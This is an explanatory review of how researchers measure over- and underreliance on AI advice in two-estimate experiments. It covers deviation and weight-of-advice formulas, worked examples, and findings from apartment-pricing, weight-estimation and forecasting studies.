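# Measuring Overreliance and Underreliance on AI Advice from First Estimates, Second Estimates and Distance to the Model

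## The two-estimate experiment and the numbers it produces

Reliance on AI advice is the influence a model's output has on a person's answer. Overreliance means giving the output more weight than it deserves, and underreliance means giving it less. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied both with many kinds of task. When the answer is a number, such as a price, a body weight or a sales forecast, they often ask for it twice. The person makes an estimate, sees a model's prediction, and then estimates again. From these three numbers, a researcher can calculate how far and in which direction the person's estimate moved, and how close it ended up to the model's prediction. The researcher needs more information to judge whether it moved too far or not far enough.

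### The procedure

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used this method in the third of four experiments on apartment prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant first practised on three apartments, guessing each price and then learning the real one. Participants then saw twelve more apartments, all in one New York neighbourhood, with eight facts about each, such as square footage, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. They estimated the price of all twelve before hearing that there was a model.

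The researchers introduced the model only after these first estimates. It was a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount to the price for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Participants then went through the twelve apartments again. For each one, the screen showed their earlier price and then the model's prediction, and they gave a final price. About a fifth of the participants saw the same predictions labeled "Human Expert".

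Eleven of the twelve apartments had sold, so the researchers could compare participants' estimates with a true price. They invented the twelfth, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the model's prediction for it would be far too high. Since it had no sale price, they could measure how far participants stayed from the model, but not how wrong they were. The design therefore needs a true value to measure accuracy, but not to measure how far participants move between their first and second estimates.

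The first estimate stands in for the answer the person would have given without the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not collect one in their first two experiments. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave a single price of their own. If that price was close to the prediction, the participant may have copied it from the model or may have had the same figure in mind from the start. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, raise the same objection to studies that only count how often people agree with an AI system.

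Most researchers who study whether reliance is appropriate ask participants for their answer twice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and found that 20 used a sequential protocol, in which the advice is a separate step in the decision. Four used a concurrent protocol, in which the advice is visible from the start, and some used both. The review excluded experiments that measured only agreement or switching, so sequential protocols may well be less common in the wider literature.

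### Where the design came from

Psychologists call this set-up the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the estimate and is responsible for it, and the "advisor" is whoever or whatever supplies the advice. The name and the design come from *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), Sniezek and Buckley thought existing research had overlooked people who hear, for example, a doctor's or a lawyer's opinion and then decide alone. Research on group decisions mostly dealt with equals who had to reach a joint answer, and research on individual judgement left other people out. The judge-advisor system gives the two parties different roles and removes most of the social interaction, so that the effect of the advice itself can be seen.

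Some early experiments asked for a choice between options rather than a number. Treffenstädt notes that the usual measure for such tasks is the proportion of decisions in which the judge's final answer matches the advice. This measure is coarse because five questions allow only six possible scores, and it cannot distinguish a judge who was half persuaded from one who was not persuaded at all. Many researchers came to prefer numerical estimates because they can move a little or a lot on a single trial. Treffenstädt refers readers to Harvey and Fischer for the usual formula, weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge covers.

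In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgement task, then withdrew feedback and made advice available. All the judges took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, as one would expect of people trying to be accurate. But even experienced judges took some advice from novices, and they took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements. Harvey and Fischer concluded that people take advice to improve the judgement, to avoid rejecting help outright, and to share responsibility when an error would have serious consequences. Only the first reason has to do with the adviser being right, so movement towards advice is, on its own, poor evidence that a person believes it.

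Many of these experiments soon dropped the human adviser. Treffenstädt describes studies in which the "advisor" was a series of computer-generated numbers, or answers from earlier participants. Sniezek and two co-authors complained in 2004 that an absent adviser cannot react to the judge or try to persuade them, and that the research no longer covered half of the relationship. Their complaint matters little for advice from a regression formula, which does not react to its users outside the laboratory either, but it matters more for a chatbot that answers objections.

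Statistical models had served as advisers in these experiments from the beginning. In *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts*, Lim and O'Connor (1995) had people make a forecast, showed them a statistical forecast, and let them adjust their own. Participants had considerable trouble putting less weight on their own forecast, and this got worse over time. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the large wave of experiments with AI as the adviser came around 2020.

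*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes a widely used version. In its first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, read that the answer was 163 pounds, and estimated again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged earlier guesses. An accurate second estimate earned a place in a raffle for $10. Participants moved further towards the number when they thought it came from an algorithm. Only the label can explain the difference, since both groups saw the same number.

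The experiment could not easily detect overreliance. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds and the advice was one pound off, so nearly any move towards the advice made an estimate more accurate.

Advice in the laboratory also differs from advice in ordinary life. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, about four fifths of which reported laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the judge and the adviser have no past or future relationship, the decision takes minutes, and the judge can't choose whether to receive advice. People who seek advice may treat it differently from people who are shown it without asking.

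### Notation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call the model's prediction m and the user's two estimates u₁ and u₂. Other authors use different terms for the same quantities.

| Symbol or term | Meaning | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, u₁ | the person's answer before seeing the model prediction | initial estimate, initial judgement |
| Model prediction, m | the number that the AI system or algorithm gives as advice | advice, advisor recommendation |
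| Second estimate, u₂ | the person's answer after seeing the model prediction | final or revised estimate |
| True value, y | the correct answer, where there is one | actual price (a in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) |
| Gap, \|m − u₁\| | the distance between the first estimate and the model prediction | distance of the advice |
| Shift, u₂ − u₁ | the change from the first estimate to the second, with its sign | adjustment, revision |

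The gap is a distance, so it is never negative. The shift is positive when a person raises their estimate and negative when they lower it. If the model predicts 900, a person who starts at 700 moves towards it with a positive shift, while a person who starts at 1,000 moves towards it with a negative one. To tell whether someone moved towards the model, one therefore needs both the sign of the shift and whether the prediction was above or below their first estimate.

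### Four people and one apartment

Suppose a model predicts that an apartment's price is 900, in thousands of dollars, and the true price is 850. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan each estimate the price, see the model's prediction, and estimate again.

| Person | First estimate (u₁) | Model prediction (m) | Second estimate (u₂) | Gap \|m − u₁\| | Shift u₂ − u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 900 | 800 | 400 | +300 |
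| Ben | 800 | 900 | 800 | 100 | 0 |
| Cleo | 890 | 900 | 910 | 10 | +20 |
| Dan | 700 | 900 | 600 | 200 | −100 |

All four first estimates were below the model's prediction, so a positive shift here is in the direction of the prediction. Ana and Ben gave the same second estimate, which was 300 above Ana's first estimate and equal to Ben's. Cleo's first estimate was within 10 of the prediction, and the second was above it. Dan lowered his estimate after seeing the higher prediction.

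The table doesn't show the reasons for these results. Dan may have taken such a high prediction as a sign of a bad model, noticed a fault in the apartment on second reading, or mistyped. Ben's zero could be the result of careful thought about the 900, or he may not have read it.

### Reliance, trust and overreliance

Reliance in this setting is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude towards the system that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance doesn't always reflect trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, and Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on AI to save time or effort.

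The experiments support this, some more strongly than others. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that the model was right. People who saw a simple model with its workings visible were more confident than people who saw a complex model as a black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, yet the two groups followed the predictions equally closely. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the difference in confidence disappeared when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

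Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a wider split. Their participants answered two-option questions on science, logic and probability, discussed some of them with a chatbot, and answered again. When the assistant had been wrong in every earlier conversation, people rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 but still followed it on 61% of the final trials. They gave the rating in a survey after the last conversation, so some of the distrust may have formed too late to affect their final answers. Even so, the questionnaire alone would not have shown how often people followed the assistant.

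*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust ratings and following the AI's recommendation, with trust accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But within each of the study's three explanation conditions the correlation was negative, although one was too weak to distinguish from zero. Because the direction of the correlation can depend on how participants are grouped, trust questionnaires can't replace observing what participants do.

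Overreliance and underreliance are further from the raw numbers than reliance is, because they are judgments about it. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This definition seems simple to apply when the advice is a label, but it doesn't work for estimates, because a predicted price is almost never exactly right. Nearly all movement towards a model would count as overreliance. Ana's revision would count because 900 is not the true price, even though it brought her much closer to that price.

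Judging whether someone relied too much or too little on a numerical prediction therefore requires a benchmark that states how much weight the prediction should have had, given how accurate the model and the person usually are. Ben's row in the table shows that he stayed at 800, but it would look the same whether or not that was a mistake. If his prices are usually about as good as the model's, and he and the model tend to make different mistakes, he ignored useful information. He was probably right to stay at 800 if he has sold apartments on that street for twenty years and the model is poor.

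## Deviation: how close the final answer is to the model

Deviation is the distance between the model's prediction and the person's final answer, |m − u₂|. It is the simplest measure of how closely a person follows a model, and it doesn't use the first estimate. If the model predicts 900, someone who answers 800 has a deviation of 100, and someone who copies the prediction has a deviation of zero.

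Without the absolute value, the same subtraction gives the signed deviation, u₂ − m, which is negative when the final answer is below the prediction and positive when it is above. With the first estimate, a researcher can also calculate the reduction in distance, |m − u₁| − |m − u₂|, which is how much closer the final answer is to the prediction than the first estimate was.

### The four people again

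In the earlier example, the model predicted 900 and the true price was 850.

| Person | u₁ | u₂ | Deviation \|m − u₂\| | Signed deviation u₂ − m | Reduction in distance | Error \|u₂ − y\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 800 | 100 | −100 | 300 | 50 |
| Ben | 800 | 800 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 50 |
| Cleo | 890 | 910 | 10 | +10 | 0 | 60 |
| Dan | 700 | 600 | 300 | −300 | −100 | 250 |

Ana and Ben have the same deviation, but only Ana moved. The reduction in distance shows this difference, but it can't tell Cleo from Ben. Cleo moved from 10 below the prediction to 10 above it, so the reduction is zero, the same as for Ben, who didn't move. If Cleo had gone up to 950, the reduction would have been −40, which looks like Dan's move away from the model, even though Cleo would have moved toward the prediction and then past it.

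The starting point also limits how large the reduction can be. Ana could have moved up to 400 closer to the prediction, and Cleo only 10. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of people who ranked stocks with an AI's help, found that participants who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40). It notes that this is partly mechanical, because nobody can move closer by more than the distance they started from. If one group in an experiment starts further away than another, it will tend to show a larger reduction even when both groups treat the advice the same way.

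Some researchers use only the size of the shift, |u₂ − u₁|. By this measure, the AI influenced Dan (100) more than Cleo (20), even though Dan moved away from its prediction. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), people whose first predictions were less accurate shifted more. The authors warn that a large influence may not reduce error. Participants with a poor AI did not become significantly more accurate after seeing its advice.

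None of these measures uses the true price. Cleo has the smallest deviation and still finished further from 850 than Ana or Ben did. Deviation does set limits on the error, though. A person's error can't be larger than their deviation plus the model's own error, and it can't be smaller than the difference between the two:

| |m − u₂| − |m − y| | ≤ |u₂ − y| ≤ |m − u₂| + |m − y|

The model's error here is 50, so anyone with a deviation of 100 is wrong by between 50 and 150. Ana and Ben are wrong by 50, and somebody who answered 1,000 would be wrong by 150. Deviation and error are nearly equal when the model is nearly exact. A person with a small deviation from a badly wrong model must be badly wrong too.

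### Clear models and black boxes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used deviation to test whether people follow a model more closely when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total. In the first three, some participants saw a clear model, which showed how much it added for each bathroom or square foot, and others saw a black box. The model used either two facts about the apartment (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight. This made four groups, and the first two experiments also had a group with no model.

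Every participant could see all eight features of each apartment, whichever model they had. The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature models to give identical predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for the ten apartments with typical layouts. A difference in deviation between the groups would therefore come from how the model looked, not what it predicted.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model practised on ten apartments, each time seeing the prediction, giving a price and then learning the sale price. They then priced twelve new apartments without learning the sale prices. The researchers expected people with the clear two-feature model to stay closer to the predictions than people with the black-box eight-feature model. On the ten typical apartments among the twelve, deviation did not differ significantly between these two groups (p = 0.5).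 The researchers had chosen the sample size for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, about 4% of the average price, so they could have missed a smaller one.

That null result comes from comparing one pair of groups. An analysis in the paper's appendix compares both clear groups with both black-box groups and finds a significant difference (p = 0.016). Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people with clear models gave final answers further from the model's predictions, and those with the clear eight-feature model deviated most.

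Following the model more closely would have helped on the ten apartments taken together, though not on every one. Overall, participants with a model made smaller errors than participants without one, but larger errors than the model itself. The two-feature model's predictions missed the sale prices by about $178,000 on average. One prediction was $560,000 too low and another was $331,000 too high. A participant who copied the high one overpriced that apartment by about a third.

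A more recent house-price experiment, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), found a similar pattern. Participants could follow the AI or set their own price, and they tended to make larger errors when they set their own. But they chose which houses to price themselves, and these may have been harder to price, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done by following the AI on those houses.

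### A small deviation from a bad prediction

The last two apartments had unusual layouts that exposed a weakness in the models. The two-feature model counts $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. Apartment 12, the invented one, squeezed its three bathrooms into 726 square feet. The formula gives

3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000.

The estimate for the same space with one bathroom instead of three would be $816,000. The eight-feature and two-feature models gave nearly the same figure, so every participant with a model saw a prediction of $1.5 million.

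People with clear models deviated less from this prediction than people with black boxes (p = 0.003). The group with the clear two-feature model gave an average price of $1.48 million. Participants without a model gave lower prices, and the researchers suspect that everyone else had anchored on the prediction, meaning that their answers shifted towards it.

The researchers treated a small deviation as a success on the typical apartments, because the model was usually more accurate than the participants. They treated it as a failure to notice a mistake on apartment 12. Deviation is calculated the same way in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing how good the prediction is. Apartment 12 had no sale price, so calling its prediction a mistake was a judgement, though it is hard to believe that two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to a one-bedroom apartment of that size.

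Apartment 11 was real, so the researchers could measure participants' errors against its sale price of $649,000. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet, and the two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million. Participants with a model made smaller errors than the model did, but larger errors than participants who had no model.

For apartment 11, the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in deviation (p = 0.379), yet people with clear models made larger errors than people with black boxes (p < 0.001). This may be because absolute deviation ignores whether an answer is above or below the prediction. If the prediction is $1.2 million, answers of $1.1 million and $1.3 million both have a deviation of $100,000, but the lower answer misses the sale price by $451,000 and the higher one by $651,000.

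The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, close to typical American prices, in case New York's prices had confused people. Again, the clear two-feature group and the black-box eight-feature group did not differ significantly in deviation on typical apartments (p = 0.626), and people with clear models stayed closer to the bad prediction for apartment 12 (p < 0.001).

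### What a first estimate added

The researchers then asked whether deviation had hidden a difference in how far the groups moved, as it does for Ana and Ben. In the third experiment, they collected two estimates from each person so they could calculate both deviation and weight of advice, the share of the gap that a person closes.

On typical apartments, the clear two-feature and black-box eight-feature groups did not differ significantly in deviation (p = 0.384) or weight of advice (p = 0.205). Average deviation ranged from $123,000 in the clear two-feature group to $142,000 in the black-box two-feature group. Average weight of advice was 0.64 in both clear groups and 0.55 in the black-box two-feature group.

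As in the first experiment, the result changes when the comparison includes all four groups. People with clear models had smaller deviations than people with black boxes (p = 0.041) and gave the advice more weight (p = 0.001), whereas in the first experiment they had followed the model less closely. The researchers had not registered the four-group comparison in advance, and an effect that changes direction between experiments is weak support for any general claim about clear models. But the third experiment also does not prove that showing a model's workings makes no difference to how closely people follow it.

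Deviation and weight of advice did not differ significantly between participants who saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" and those who saw the same predictions from a "model". Logg and colleagues had found that such labels made a difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their own participants gained more experience with the model or expert over the twelve apartments.

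The earlier result for unusual apartments did not recur. People who saw clear models gave final answers no closer to the bad predictions for apartments 11 and 12 than people who saw black boxes. The apartments and predictions were the same as before, so the difference probably came from a change in the procedure.

### Warnings about unusual apartments

The researchers suggested two reasons. The first is that a clear model puts many numbers on the screen, and people may overlook an odd layout as a result. Participants in the third experiment may have looked at the layouts more carefully because they priced each apartment before seeing the model. The second reason is anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants chose their final price while the screen still showed their guess at the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed more accurately, so for apartment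 12 they saw a higher, more misleading number. In the third experiment, the screen showed their own first price estimate instead.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested this account. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that possible anchor. All of them had the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box. Half saw a red message above the unusual apartments that pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. These apartments were apartment 12 and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million.

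The researchers switched to signed deviation for this experiment because they were sure that both of the model's predictions were too high, so a negative value meant a correction in the right direction. With absolute deviation, a participant who priced apartment 12 at $1.8 million would have received the same score as one who priced it at $1.2 million.

Participants who saw the warning went further below the predictions than those who did not (p < 0.001 for both apartments). Without the warning, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the bad predictions than people with the black box. Since they had made no guess to anchor on, this favours the explanation that they overlooked the layout. With the warning, the difference between the clear and black-box models was not significant (p = 0.996 for apartment 12 and 0.101 for the other apartment).

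The warning named the exact fault in the case, so the experiment tested whether people can correct a mistake after being told where to look. A working system would have to find the unusual cases itself. The researchers propose training a second model to do this but did not test one. False alarms might also lead people away from good predictions.

### Measuring without a first estimate

Deviation remains useful because it needs only the model's prediction and a final answer. Many organisations keep both but have no record of what their staff would have said alone. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, describe supply-chain companies where software produces a demand forecast and planners then adjust it. The size of the adjustment is the planner's deviation. Fildes and Goodwin later gathered about 147,000 forecasts from six studies of such adjustments.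 The adjustment alone doesn't show why a planner changed the forecast, which may be because of information from the sales team, a badly wrong previous forecast or optimism.

The same is true of experiments in which the advice is visible from the start. Raees and Papangelis note that these designs offer fewer objective measures of reliance, because researchers cannot observe a change of mind. Researchers can still measure deviation, and a comparison group can partly make up for the missing first estimates.

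In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 people used nine facts about each high-school student to forecast the student's percentile rank on a mathematics test. People who saw a statistical model's forecasts and could use them as they liked gave answers that were, on average, 8.18 percentiles from the model's. The average distance was 18.66 percentiles for people who did not see the model's forecasts. The study assigned people to these groups at random, so the difference of about 10 percentiles is good evidence that seeing the forecasts moved people's answers towards them.

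This comparison gives an average effect and can't identify who moved. A drop of 10 percentiles could mean that everyone moved some of the way, or that about half the group copied the model and the rest ignored it. Movement away from the model can also cancel movement towards it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often people accept AI advice on decisions with a fixed set of answers. Where first answers are missing, it makes a similar comparison with a group without AI. When the people with advice had moved away from the AI's recommendation, the paper sets the acceptance rate for that case to zero, so its averages reflect rejection of the advice but not movement in the opposite direction.

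Average deviation also depends on which answers are included. Dietvorst and colleagues let another group overrule the model on at most ten of the twenty students. On those ten, people who had chosen to use the model deviated from it by an average of 10.58 percentiles, compared with 8.18 for people who could use the model freely. But the overruling group had picked the ten forecasts they most wanted to change. The free group's ten largest adjustments averaged 12.82 percentiles, more than the overruling group's 10.58.

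### Direction and scale

Someone can use the model's prediction and still end up far from it. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated values such as house prices with an AI prediction and several similar cases for comparison. One participant noticed that the AI had priced all the similar houses too low, so they adjusted its prediction for the new house upward. Absolute deviation would be the same for someone who never looked at the prediction but happened to end up equally far from it. Signed deviation shows that the answer was above the prediction, but not where the person started. Ana and Ben both have a signed deviation of −100, and so would someone who started at 1,200 and came down past the prediction to 800.

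Signed deviations can cancel out when averaged. If one person answers 100 above the prediction and another 100 below it, their average signed deviation is zero, but their average absolute deviation is 100. A group's average answer can therefore be very close to the model's prediction even when few of its members' answers are.

Deviation has the units of the task, so it is hard to compare between tasks. The first two apartment experiments, for example, used the same apartments at different prices. For apartment 12, the average answer in the clear two-feature group was $20,000 below the prediction at New York prices and $4,000 below it at the lower prices. The first gap is five times the second in dollars but about half as large as a share of the prediction (1.3% against 2.7%). Neither gap can be sensibly compared with a deviation of 8.18 percentiles on a mathematics test.

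Dividing the deviation by the prediction turns dollars into percentages, but it doesn't account for how far from the model people would have been without its advice. On an easy task, where people and the model nearly agree from the start, percentage deviations will be small even if nobody reads the advice. Dividing by the deviation of a group that didn't see the model's predictions corrects for this. In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the average deviation was 8.18 for people who could use the forecasts freely and 18.66 for people who had not seen them, a ratio of 0.44. To make the same correction for one person on one answer, a researcher needs that person's first estimate, which shows how far from the model they started.

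## Weight of advice: the share of the gap that a person closes

Weight of advice (WOA) is the share of the gap between a person's first estimate and the model's prediction that they close with their second estimate. Ana's first estimate was 400 below the prediction and she raised it by 300, so her WOA is 300/400, or 0.75. WOA is the most common measure of reliance in two-estimate experiments, and most of the debate over whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from other people relies on it.

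### Deriving the formula

Suppose that a person's second estimate is a weighted average of their first estimate and the model's prediction. If the prediction gets a weight of w, the first estimate gets the rest, 1 − w:

u₂ = (1 − w)u₁ + w·m

Subtracting u₁ from both sides gives u₂ − u₁ = w(m − u₁), and dividing by m − u₁ gives the formula:

WOA = w = (u₂ − u₁) / (m − u₁)

A WOA of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a WOA of 1 means they adopted the prediction. A WOA of 0.5 means they gave their first estimate and the prediction equal weight. A value above 1 means they went past the prediction, and a value below 0 means they moved away from it. If the first estimate already equals the prediction, WOA is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

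| Person | u₂ − u₁ | m − u₁ | WOA | Version with absolute values | Weight on own estimate (1 − WOA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +300 | +400 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | +100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | +20 | +10 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Dan | −100 | +200 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The formula works whether the prediction is above or below the first estimate. Someone who starts at 1,000 and comes down to 950 has a shift of −50 and a distance to the prediction of −100, so their WOA is 0.5. The units cancel out, so WOAs from estimates in dollars and in percentiles can be compared. Dividing every price by ten would change all the deviations but not WOA. Converting the prices to a logarithmic scale, which treats equal percentage changes as equal steps, would change WOA. Ana would then have closed 80% of the gap instead of 75%.

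Although the derivation starts from a weighted average, a person doesn't have to average anything to have a WOA. Any second estimate corresponds to some value of w, as long as the first estimate and the prediction differ. For example, Dan's second estimate of 600 equals 1.5 times his first estimate of 700 minus half of the model's prediction of 900, though he probably didn't calculate it that way.

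*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows what a person would have to believe for the weight to be rational. Suppose the person treats their own estimate and the advice as two uncertain estimates of the true value, and r is the variance of their own errors divided by the variance of the adviser's errors. The best combination is then (u₁ + r·m) / (1 + r), so the weight on the advice is w = r / (1 + r), which gives r = w / (1 − w). Ana's weight of 0.75 gives r = 3, so she acted as if the model's errors had a third of the variance of her own. Cleo's and Dan's weights would require a negative variance, which is impossible, so this account cannot explain what they did. Even Ana may have moved for some other reason, such as wanting to share the blame.

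### Absolute values and other variants

Some researchers divide the size of the shift by the size of the gap, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|. This gives the same result as the signed formula for Ana, Ben and Cleo, but it gives Dan 0.5 for going down from 700 to 600, the same score he would get for going up to 800, halfway toward the model. This also affects averages. If one person has a signed WOA of 0.5 and another −0.5, their average is 0, but the version with absolute values gives 0.5. Researchers can convert signed values to absolute ones by dropping the minus sign, but they need the original estimates to convert them back.

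Other researchers report the weight on the person's own estimate, which is 1 − WOA. An average weight of 0.7 on people's own estimates therefore means an average WOA of 0.3. Averages can't be converted between WOA and r in this way. For example, two people with WOAs of 0.2 and 0.8 have r values of 0.25 and 4, which average 2.125, but their average WOA of 0.5 corresponds to an r of 1.

WOA is also related to deviation, because the distance that remains after the second estimate is |m − u₂| = |1 − WOA| × |m − u₁|. Ana has a quarter of her original gap left. Ben and Cleo both have all of theirs left, although Ben's WOA is 0 and Cleo's is 2.

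### Typical values with human advisers

If two people are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will usually be better than either estimate alone. A person who hears a randomly chosen person's estimate should therefore have a WOA of about 0.5. Logg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people moved only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and one explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's.

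In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023) found a slightly higher average WOA of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42) across 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. Their definition of advice included advice from algorithms, but most of the research concerned advice from people.

WOA depended most on how the adviser was described to participants. It averaged 0.48 when the description suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. The paper's analyses give conflicting results on whether the neutral and poor-advice conditions differ. With a neutral description, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast. Age, gender and how individualistic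 the participants' culture was did not predict WOA, although very few of the studies included children or people over 65.

The average of 0.39 may be too high. The meta-analysis found signs that studies with low values were missing from the literature, and researchers usually count movement away from advice as zero, which also raises averages. A new experiment should not be expected to reproduce 0.39, because nearly all the variance in the results came from differences between studies and between conditions within them. Sampling error accounted for only 0.16% of it.

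### Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments

After the photograph experiment, Logg and colleagues again changed only the label on the advice, but chose tasks for which an algorithm might seem less suitable. In one, participants forecast the positions of ten songs on the next Billboard Hot 100 chart. In another, they read about a man or woman and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find a possible date, and how much he or she would enjoy the date's company.

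| Task | Participants | Human source | WOA, "algorithm" | WOA, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song positions | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 other people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The same photograph, new sample | 102 | one other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In all four comparisons, people gave the algorithm more weight, with differences of 0.12 to 0.16. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

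Participants had good reason to move a long way toward the advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, because in these experiments it was usually an average of many people's estimates. They preferred the algorithm's advice to other people's, but they generally relied more on their own first estimates and moved less than halfway toward the advice. The exception was the group that saw the algorithm label in the small repeat of the photograph task.

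Another experiment tested this preference for one's own estimate more directly. Before making an estimate, its 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. They chose the algorithm's over another participant's 88% of the time, but over their own only 66% of the time. Logg and colleagues had to measure choices because WOA can't be calculated for advice that people give themselves.

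Logg and colleagues also compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, with 301 people from Mechanical Turk. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probabilities of three events: high electric car deliveries by Tesla, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and an early start to Britain's exit from the European Union. The lay participants again gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% typical of research on advice. The two groups also differed in age, and 67 of the 70 professionals were men, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

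### Studies that find no difference, or the reverse

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. It found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Logg and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict their own results, because their participants received no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. Participants in the 2015 studies had also preferred the algorithm or been indifferent before seeing any mistakes.

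Feedback therefore seems a promising explanation. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) tested it over ten rounds in which 87 participants forecast river levels and decided how high to stack sandbags. They received the same forecasts from either an "algorithm" or a human "expert", saw the adviser's average past error, and learned the real water level after each round. The first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their money.

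From the first round to the second, WOA changed by about the same amount for the algorithm and expert labels, so the bad forecast did not turn people against the algorithm in particular. Between the second round and the tenth, WOA rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert. Over the whole experiment, it averaged 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert. This is fairly weak evidence of growing appreciation of the algorithm, because the analysis of later rounds included only 76 people and the difference of 0.28 was significant only at the 10% level. Leffrang and colleagues also used the formula with absolute values, so a participant who distrusted the forecast and moved away from it would have counted as following it.

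In other experiments, the label made no clear difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no clear difference between advice labeled "model" and advice labeled "Human Expert" when people estimated apartment prices. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, with advice from a GPT model. The students gave the advice about as much weight when it was labeled as coming from an "AI chatbot" as when it was labeled as coming from a human "expert".

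Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game in which 69 people predicted outcomes such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. The average WOA was 0.38 for advice from the city's own AI system, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand, so no AI system was involved. Each source also appeared with different forecasting tasks, always in the same order, so even a clear difference in WOA could have come from the tasks.

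Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, used real answers from a language model. Students in Osaka read 30 news articles and estimated what percentage of each had been written by a person rather than by GPT-2, an early language model. Each student then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and gave a final answer. Across 87 students in sessions held in 2023 and 2024, the average WOA was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for fellow students. This gap is larger than any that Logg and colleagues found, but here the advice itself differed, not just the label. The two sources were almost equally accurate on average, although the spread of their answers may have differed.

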